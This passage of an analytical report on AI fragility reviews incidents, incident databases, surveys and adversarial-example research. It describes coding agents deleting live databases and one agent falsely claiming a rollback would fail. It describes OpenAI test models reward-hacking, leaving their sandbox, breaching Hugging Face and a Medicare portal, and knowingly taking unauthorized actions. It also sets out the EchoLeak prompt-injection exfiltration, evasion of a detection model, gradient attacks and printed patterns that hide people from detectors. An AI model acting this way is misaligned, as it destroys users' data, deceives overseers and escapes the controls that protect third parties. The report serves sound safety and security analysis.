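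The attack began with an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. If the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email together with confidential material, follow the planted instructions and send some of that material to the attacker. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on a link. The attack could expose anything Copilot could retrieve for the recipient, including messages and internal documents.

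Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers before the disclosure and said that it had affected no customers. As far as anyone knows, the EchoLeak vulnerability led to no incident. Microsoft's statement deserves some weight because the company can examine its own logs. But a theft of this kind would look much like normal use of the assistant, so it is harder to rule out than a break-in that leaves damage behind.

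EchoLeak is the best example of adversarial vulnerability of these cases. The researchers built the input themselves and could repeat the failure, so they didn't have to infer its cause afterwards. Microsoft used a second model to detect planted instructions, but the researchers got past it by phrasing the text as if it were meant for the human recipient. They showed that a deployed assistant could fail in this way, but did not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

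The attack also depended on Copilot being able to read confidential information and send it outside the company. If it had lacked either ability, the hostile email could have exposed little or nothing confidential.

### A coding agent deletes a live database

A coding agent can cause serious damage with no attacker involved. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, published a first-hand account of losing his company's live database to the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

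According to Crane, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed both the live data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The newest backup Crane had elsewhere was three months old.

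Car-rental customers turned up that weekend to collect vehicles, but the businesses no longer had records of their bookings. Crane helped the businesses piece the bookings together from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later restored the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the agent had used an older interface without the usual delay before a deletion becomes final, and that the company had since added one.

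The agent responded to an unexpected credentials problem by taking a drastic step based on a false assumption, which fits brittleness reasonably well. But the token gave far more access than the task required, the backups were stored alongside the original data, and the interface carried out the command immediately. Crane said he had created the token to manage web domains and had not known that it could delete storage. With a narrower token, the same mistake would have produced only an error message.

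Crane also published the agent's explanation, according to which it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This apparent confession drew a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an action will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it describes the process that led to the action. The logged commands and Railway's confirmation that one of them deleted the volume are much stronger evidence.

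In a similar case in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, reported that an agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but it did. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company moved to separate development databases from live ones. The two accounts show that this failure can happen even when an agent has been told to leave things alone, but they do not show how often it happens.

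### Models under test reach outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and onto the internet, where they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and that the models had gone looking for the test's answers. An unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

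The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected. Both companies had to investigate and rebuild, and OpenAI paused some training. Booth (2026) noted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the consequences could have been much worse if the models had reached a hospital or a power grid.

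In late May, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorized communication between agents and improper internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). As at Kenwood, the warning did not reach the people making the decision. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant what the team had found was, and the tests resumed.

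The other incident had happened on June 18 but became public later. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted Australian Medicare statistics portal during what officials described as a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model obtained both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patient records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

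OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August but told the Australian government only on September 10, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The delay did further damage because, for nearly three months, the agency responsible for the portal had no reason to look for an intruder or repair the weakness. The hack involved four government systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it unacceptable, as Hollingworth reported in *Breached!* (2026).

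### Fragility, goals or isolation

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, blamed the Hugging Face incident largely on poor isolation. She told Booth that sandboxes, the software enclosures that separate a test from other systems, are notoriously insecure. This one was never fully isolated because it kept a connection to another service. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet. On this view, it is unsurprising that a model instructed to break into software also tries to break out of its sandbox.

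Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety lab Apollo Research, was more worried about control of the models. He asked what anyone should expect of much more powerful models if companies cannot contain one this capable. OpenAI's August account supports both concerns. The company acknowledged that safeguards were missing, but also traced the intrusion to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score in a way its developers did not intend.

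The test contained 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Some noted in their reasoning that an action was probably unauthorized and took it anyway. This is a failure of specification in Arnold and Toner's sense, because the training had rewarded success without giving enough weight to the limits on how to achieve it.

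Still, parts of the record do resemble fragility. One agent hesitated over an unauthorized action, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. This is close to prompt injection, except that no outsider had planted the text. Many agents also misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test. They already had the correct answers but had read a public version of the grading code that required more, so they continued the intrusion for days without improving their scores. Booth was therefore mistaken in reporting in July that the stolen information had raised the scores.

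OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Good behavior that largely disappears in another setting is brittle in the ordinary sense. But the comparison changed several things at once, including what the models had been told about their role, so it does not show which change mattered. It also does not show that a small or odd input made the models fail.

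The Hugging Face incident had more to do with the agents' goals and isolation than with fragility. The agents competently pursued a goal their developers did not want, and the barriers were too weak to contain them. Making them better at recognizing altered images or planted text would not have removed their reason to cheat. Stronger isolation or live monitoring might have stopped them. OpenAI estimates that its monitors, which were not running on this test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

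The sequence of events is well established because both companies investigated it from their own side, but the causes are less certain. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. So the explanation of how the behavior developed during training in May and June rests mostly on OpenAI's own work.

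Even less is known about why the Medicare incident happened. If officials are right that the model was doing health research, the special conditions of a hacking test can't explain it. Possible causes include too much persistence and a misunderstanding of what the task allowed, which would need different remedies. The delay in reporting also makes it hard to judge how unusual the incident was. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time.

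In the table below, "failed link" means the link that failed in the chain from error to incident. "Certainty of cause" means how well the evidence explains the failure, since the events themselves are mostly well documented.

| Case | Trigger | Failed link | Harm | Certainty of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood High School, 2025 | Image of a student's hand and a bag of chips | Wrong output; principal missed the cancellation | Armed police handcuffed and searched four teenagers | High for the missed cancellation, moderate for the model error |
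| Parkville High School, 2025 | Unknown object or image | Wrong output; alert led to a police search | Students moved while police searched the building | Low |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Poor image of another man | False match; lineup repeated the error | Wrongful arrest and about 30 hours in custody | High for the police procedure, moderate for the model error |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email with planted instructions | Wrong output; detection model missed the attack | No known exploitation | High |
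| PocketOS, 2026 | Credentials problem during a routine task | Wrong action; no confirmation or limit on the token | Temporary loss of live data, disrupted car rentals | High for the excessive access, moderate for the agent's error |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Very hard hacking test with reduced safeguards | Misdirected goals; weak isolation; no live monitoring | Access to internal data and credentials | Moderate to high |
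| Medicare portal, 2026 | Reported health research task | Unauthorized action; nobody noticed for about two months | Access to non-public files, late notification | Low |

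## Incident counts and surveys

Case reports show how a failure can lead to harm, but not how often this happens. Two public collections provide counts of AI incidents, and experts or managers have answered questions about such incidents in several surveys.

### How the databases collect cases

The nonprofit AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms" involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors either attach it to an existing incident or give it a new number. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) counted more than 1,200 incidents since the database's launch in November 2020. Editors had added 279 in 2025, about 30 a month. The numbering went from 1250, the Kenwood false alarm of October 2025, to 1697 by September 21, 2026, an increase of almost 450 in eleven months. According to Mills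 (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, editors added 179 between August and October 2026, about 60 a month. The pace has therefore roughly doubled in a year.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It scans news articles worldwide, uses AI models to pick out the relevant ones, and groups those that seem to describe the same event. It also includes hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. Its monthly counts climbed steeply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and now run into the hundreds, several times those of the AI Incident Database. Both collections cover incidents worldwide, so the gap must come from how they define and find them.

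### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries in a database is a product of three terms:

> recorded incidents = number of uses × chance of an incident per use × share of incidents that someone records

The AI Incident Database's rate of new incidents could have doubled because people used AI more, because each use became more likely to cause an incident, or because a larger share of incidents was recorded. If people used AI three times as much as a year earlier and the recorded share stayed the same, a doubled count would mean that the chance of an incident per use had fallen by a third. The count could also have doubled without any change in the systems if editors and journalists found twice as many of the incidents that occurred.

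Nobody knows how many times AI systems are used, and the best adoption data cover only firms and working hours. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Hours are a poor measure of the number of uses, because an hour can include three questions to a chatbot or thousands of commands from an agent. They also miss systems such as gun detectors, which check images all day without anyone operating them.

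The share of incidents that get recorded is also unknown, and it depends on press attention. Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents incidents that grab attention or relate to current debates. The handcuffing of a teenager over a bag of chips makes national news, but an alert that staff cancel within two minutes normally doesn't. Editors also sometimes add incidents years after they happen. In September 2026, they added the October 2022 arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant and a 2024 knife attack in Zurich, so part of the growth in entries comes from older incidents.

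Military incidents are the hardest to count. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. According to Shabibi, the Pentagon also keeps secret the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Project Maven's algorithms supported. A database built from news stories will miss most such cases.

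Entries also vary widely in scale. One incident number can cover a single mistaken arrest or a program that affected thousands of people. An automated monitor may also list one incident as two events, such as an arrest and the lawsuit over it a year later.

### How much of the record is fragility

Only one of the five newest incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page on September 21 involved a model error. In that case, a medical note-taking tool invented a patient's drug use. In two others, police officers had used license-plate readers to track women they were involved with. The remaining two were a man's arrest over fake sexual images and the Zurich attack, whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT to plan it.

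Hoffmann sorted incidents more systematically, first deriving six "mechanisms of harm" from earlier cases and then applying them to a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. Three mechanisms are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because it doesn't suit its setting. One incident can involve several mechanisms.

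AI failure was the most common category, with 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). Allowing for sampling error alone, the share in the full database could be anywhere from about 38% to 51%. This range does not apply to all AI incidents in the world. In another 48 cases Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one.

Those 89 incidents include failures other than fragility, because Hoffmann defines failure to include any error, malfunction, decline in performance or biased output. One of her examples is an Arkansas algorithm that set home care hours for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries. That was an ordinary software error, which would recur whenever the algorithm received the same answers. A model that consistently scores one group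 too harshly is also wrong without being fragile. The database also records at least eleven wrongful arrests after false face matches. These are better candidates for fragility, since poor images may have caused some of them.

Fragility can also appear under the other headings. An attack on a model exploits adversarial vulnerability by definition, but Hoffmann found that most recorded attacks were experiments that harmed nobody, such as a demonstration that a Tesla's autopilot could be made to veer into oncoming traffic. Outside the laboratory, attackers mostly wanted to bypass chatbots' safeguards. The 44.5% is thus best read as a rough upper limit on brittleness in the sample. Estimating the actual share would require knowing whether each system normally handled similar inputs correctly and what was different during the incident, which news stories rarely report.

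Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. These incidents show that simple systems can do serious damage, but comparing their risk with that of advanced systems requires knowing how often people use each kind.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

A before-and-after comparison can sometimes make up for a missing denominator, and the number of airstrikes is at least roughly known. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars records to compare alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle Airbase. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, which can be used to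 calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes for the other 19. The share of strikes that hurt civilians rose from about nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but this rise could easily be due to chance.

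American policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules would tend to produce more strikes and more deaths per strike, and the table shows both. The change took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers two sets of rules.

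Maven could have pushed the figures in the same direction by finding more people and vehicles to shoot at, as it did at Barisha. Dividing deaths by strikes would then hide part of its effect. Separating the two causes would require knowing which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi's article itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

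The figures still don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, but they don't rule it out either, because looser rules could have masked an improvement. Even if Maven did raise the death toll, fragility may not be the reason.

### What experts and managers report

Surveys can cover harms that never reach the news. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be over the next five years, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

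One of the 24 risks is security vulnerabilities in AI systems, a category that includes the attacks discussed here. Experts did not place it among the five most severe risks if governments and companies carried on as usual. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, they still gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe on average, but gave only five risks more than 10%. Security vulnerabilities were not among those five, so the average estimate for them was between 5% and 10%.

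That is high for a million deaths but less startling for $100 billion, which is about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. The 24 risks also overlap, so a single disaster could count under several headings. The estimates therefore can't be combined as if the risks were independent. If they were, and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Saeri and colleagues describe the values as expert belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies". The study shows what specialists worry about and which sectors they consider exposed, including national security. It doesn't measure how often a deployed model fails, and many of the experts presumably know about the same publicized incidents.

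Managers can at least report what happened in their own organizations. BSI, the British standards body, published *The cost of AI failure* in October 2026. A companion report, *Human by Design* (2026), gives its main result, that "75% of organizations have experienced an AI failure in the last year". The figure presumably comes from BSI's poll this year of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets and seven sectors. If Yotzov and colleagues are right that only 69% of firms use AI, the figure can't describe businesses in general, so BSI probably reached larger or keener users.

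"AI failure" could also cover anything from a chatbot that gives out the wrong opening hours to an agent that deletes a live database. Only 47% of the businesses have a formal process for managing AI incidents, according to Mills, so many of the other respondents were probably relying on memory or hearsay. BSI sells training and certification in AI management, so it stands to gain if the problem looks large.

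Even with a perfect definition, the share of firms with at least one failure says little about the failure rate. If a firm uses a system *n* times a year and each use fails independently with probability *f*, then

> chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 75% of surveyed firms report at least one AI failure in a year, the implied failure rate depends on how often they use AI. It is about one in 720 uses for firms that use AI a thousand times a year, and about one in 72,000, a hundred times lower, for firms that use it 100,000 times.

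The wording of the questions matters as well. BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025), which drew on polls of more than 850 leaders, found that 32% felt AI had been a source of risk or weakness. This question differs from the earlier one, so the two results don't show that failures more than doubled in a year. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in a survey for IBM, four in five of 3,221 executives at large employers in Europe and the Gulf said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year. The BSI and IBM surveys make it hard to believe that AI failures are rare in large companies, but neither distinguishes failures caused by fragile models from those caused by bad data, careless users or weak access controls.

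### What a real incident rate would require

Commercial aviation has a real accident rate because airlines log every departure, international rules define an accident, and the law requires operators to report one. The International Civil Aviation Organization counted 95 accidents in about 37 million scheduled departures in 2024, or roughly 2.6 per million. Since 1976, NASA has also collected confidential reports of near misses in the United States, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. These reports expose hazards before anyone dies, but NASA warns against calculating rates from them because they are voluntary.

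For AI, the first step would be a log of uses, counted in a unit that suits the system, such as images for a gun detector, searches for face recognition, or commands for a coding agent. The log would also have to record the model's version and the conditions of use, because an overall average would hide brittleness. With a fixed definition of an incident, the count would not grow just because the press took an interest in a new kind of harm. Hoffmann wants governments to make reporting mandatory and require detailed information about the system involved, which would also help to separate fragility from other causes.

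Near misses may be the easiest to count, because many systems already store them as canceled alerts, rejected target suggestions and blocked commands. They are far more common than injuries, so a rise in them would show up sooner. Armed forces are unlikely to publish these logs, but they could let an inspector general examine them and release only the totals. For Somalia, even a note in each strike's file on whether Maven had flagged the target would have allowed a much better comparison.

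## Experiments on image recognition and game-playing systems

Laboratory experiments can give a failure rate, unlike incident records, because researchers choose every input and count every failure. But the results depend heavily on what the researchers allow the attacker to know and change.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

The current line of research began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. One leading network labeled all the altered photographs in one set as ostriches.

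Random noise reduced accuracy far less than deliberate changes did. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them hardly readable to people. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but this transfer between models makes some black-box attacks possible.

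The original search was slow, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster method based on how models are trained. A training algorithm computes a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and then the loss's *gradient*, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. An attacker who has the model can instead compute the gradient for the image's pixels and change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. A single such step made one network misread 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

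Goodfellow and colleagues thought the attack worked because networks are nearly linear, so many tiny changes to the input add up. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are especially nonlinear in the direction of the attack.

The fast attack can also be used in a defense, by generating altered digits during training and teaching the network their correct labels. This cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection in this experiment, leaving the error rate between 86% and 91%.

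### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this defense, called *adversarial training*, its standard mathematical form:

> min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

*x* is an image, *y* its correct label, and *f_θ* the model with parameters *θ*. *L* is the loss, and *E* is the average over the training images. The attacker picks *δ*, a change to the image, from the permitted set *S*. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer part finds the parameters that give the lowest average loss under those changes.

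In the most common test, *S* contains every change that moves no color value by more than 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Nobody can check all of these changes, so the training algorithm searches for a bad one step by step:

1. Start with a small random change to the image.
2. Compute the gradient for the pixels and move each color value a small, fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
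3. Pull any value that has gone past the limit back to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, typically ten times in all.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image, then continue with other images.

The search in steps 1 to 4 is called *projected gradient descent*, and it can also be used to attack finished models. With ten rounds, each training step takes about nine times as much computation.

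If the loss were small for every permitted change to an image, no permitted attack could succeed. But the search for the worst change may miss it. Mądry and colleagues reran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and always ended at similar losses, which suggests that it comes close to the worst case. This isn't proof, so the accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the true accuracy against permitted attacks, and certificates provide a lower limit.

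### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as horses and ships, and limits the attacks to changing each pixel's color values by at most 8/255 of their full range. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly under attack.

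| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no defense | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Current leader, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It still ranked first in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used it for comparison. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RobustBench lists a best robust accuracy of only 42.66%, with a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

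Accuracy under attack has risen from zero to 74%, mostly because of adversarial training, but this is still far below what a security system needs. An attacker can often choose which image to alter. If the model has an independent 26% chance of misclassifying each image under attack, an attacker with ten images to choose from has a 95% chance that at least one will work.

Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the defended models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same design. Their robust accuracy averaged 46.7%, with a limit of 4/255. Many of the undefended scores came from older training recipes, so the real loss of accuracy may be somewhat larger.

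These averages imply that adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only if attackers supply more than roughly 15% of the images. This assumes that an undefended model fails on every attacked image and that all errors are equally harmful. Attackers will never supply close to 15% of the images a school's gun detector processes. Errors aren't equally harmful in practice, since an attacker will pick the moment when a miss does the most damage. But a buyer who worries mainly about accidents could easily get more of them by insisting on a model that resists attacks.

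### Why so many defenses failed

Most defenses have done much worse than adversarial training when attacked properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. Some added a processing step with no gradient in front of the model, while others changed the image at random, so that the gradient changed direction each time.

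The defenses had blocked the usual way of finding the weak spots without removing them. Against the first kind of defense, the attackers replaced the processing step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against the second, they averaged the gradient over many random changes. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the defenders had set. The results for adversarial training, which did not hide gradients, held up.

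The episode shows how hard it is to test a defense. The defender has to rule out every method of attack, including those nobody has invented, while an attacker needs only one that works. Developers tend to test against the attacks they know and may stop when those fail. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs that a test is inadequate. One is an attack that fails on some images even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack must be faulty, because an unlimited attacker could simply replace the image.

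*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) reports that researchers had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses by 2025. Standard tests have made overstated claims of robustness less common but haven't ended them. In 2024 an add-on called MeanSparse appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the add-on then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the model's original score. Such adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time and, as RobustBench acknowledges, can't be standardized. A vendor's claim that a product withstood standard attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless someone has also tested it with attacks designed for it.

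### Would larger models solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained models of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality and fitted curves to the results. From these curves, they predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise slowly and level off near 90%. Their record-setting model needed a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, while reaching that level would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

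To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model misclassified. They also misclassified many of them. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy is about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or made it look like something else, such as a horse that looked like a different animal. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

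Part of the measured failure therefore comes from a flaw in the test. The match between the human score and the predicted ceiling is suggestive, but results from three people from the same laboratory looking at thumbnails aren't enough to establish the limit. The prediction also extrapolates the curves to several hundred million times more computing power, and a better training method could change it entirely.

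No such method has appeared on the leaderboard in the two years since, and Bunzel's July 2026 survey found no CIFAR-10 entry published after 2024. This fits the prediction that further gains would be slow and expensive, but researchers may also have lost interest in the problem. The leaderboard isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Brittleness without an attacker

Ordinary changes in conditions reduce accuracy less than attacks do, but every user encounters them. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, frost and motion blur, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a standard network of that period, classifies about 76% of clean images correctly but only about 39% of the corrupted ones.

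A change of location alone can make an image recognition model less reliable. The WILDS benchmark, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), includes photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras. When a model moved from familiar cameras to cameras in new places, its accuracy fell only from about 76% to 72%, but a score that gives every species equal weight fell from 47 to 31. The model still recognized common animals and empty frames but did much worse on rare species, a weakness that would be serious in a security camera, where the rare class matters most.

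Models trained on huge collections of internet images are much more accurate on unusual images. In 2021 Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI compared their model CLIP with an older network that had the same 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the older network 25.2%. On photographs of household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, the scores were 72.3% and 32.6%.

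The size of the training collection explains only part of that large improvement. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests included the ImageNet-C corruptions, changes of artistic style, masks over the picture and inserted objects. Ten times as much training data reduced the failure rate by an average of 3.2%. At that rate, going from the smallest collection to the largest would cut failures by only 13% or 14%, about as much as a single tenfold increase in model size, which reduced them by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on far more data.

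Adversarial training didn't solve this problem either. Zimmerli found that it helped a standard network handle structural changes better, but not changes in color.

Internet data probably helps most when it includes something like the new conditions. CLIP had presumably seen plenty of sketches, so they were hardly new to it, but there are far fewer public thermal images of armored vehicles under netting. Testing can also narrow the range of conditions a model handles well. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it passes those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered them. The same mechanism is familiar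 from civilian machine learning. By the Pentagon's own figures, Maven's accuracy halved in bad weather, which suggests that military systems can be brittle too.

### Printed patterns and real cameras

The attacks on the leaderboard change the pixel values in an image file. Someone walking past a camera can't edit the file, so they have to change the scene instead, for example with a printed pattern. The pattern has to work even when printing alters its colors, the material wrinkles, or the lighting, distance and viewing angle change.

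Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but most did not transfer between systems, and overall success was much lower than earlier papers had implied. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must prevent detection during nearly the whole approach.

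Earlier experiments used research models and usually counted individual video frames. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) ran the stop-sign experiment that Arnold and Toner recount. In the stationary tests, they photographed the stickered sign from about 1.5 to 12 meters away, and at angles of up to 60 degrees from close by. The stickers fooled the model in every image, but the model was a classifier that only had to name a sign already cropped out of the picture. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) found that standard detectors, which search a whole scene for objects, mostly still recognized the stickered signs. Eykholt's team then designed new patterns specifically against a detector, and these worked.

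The closest test to surveillance is *Adversarial T-shirt!* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who printed a pattern on a shirt to hide its wearer from a person detector. The table compares success rates in simulation or indoors with those under more realistic conditions.

| Test | Simulation or laboratory | Realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign, against a classifier | 100% of images | 84.8% of frames from a moving car |
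| Poster over a stop sign, against the detector it was designed for | more than 85% of frames | 72.5% of frames outdoors |
| Poster over a stop sign, against a different detector | 85.9% of frames | 40.2% of frames outdoors |
| Printed T-shirt, against a person detector | 74% in simulation | 57% of frames when worn |

The attacks were about 13 to 46 percentage points less effective outside the laboratory. The drop was largest when the attackers had not designed the pattern for the detector in use, which is the normal situation for an outsider. All of these detectors are now old, and the figures may be higher or lower for current ones.

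The detection rate per frame is also a poor measure of whether an intruder gets past a camera. The detector still found the wearer of the T-shirt in 43% of frames. If the frames were independent and one detection were enough to raise the alarm, the system would catch the wearer within ten frames more than 99% of the time. But neighboring frames are similar, so someone standing at a favorable angle could stay hidden for a while. A system that requires several detections in a row, to avoid false alarms, would also be much easier to evade. The same shirt could therefore work against one installation but fail against another that runs the same model.

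Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) placed printed patterns on and around parked cars and found that they substantially weakened a detector working on aerial images. For an army, this is close to ordinary camouflage, except that the pattern targets software and may look conspicuous to a person. That could help the side running the detector, as long as a person still looks at the images.

### A superhuman Go program and a weak-looking opponent

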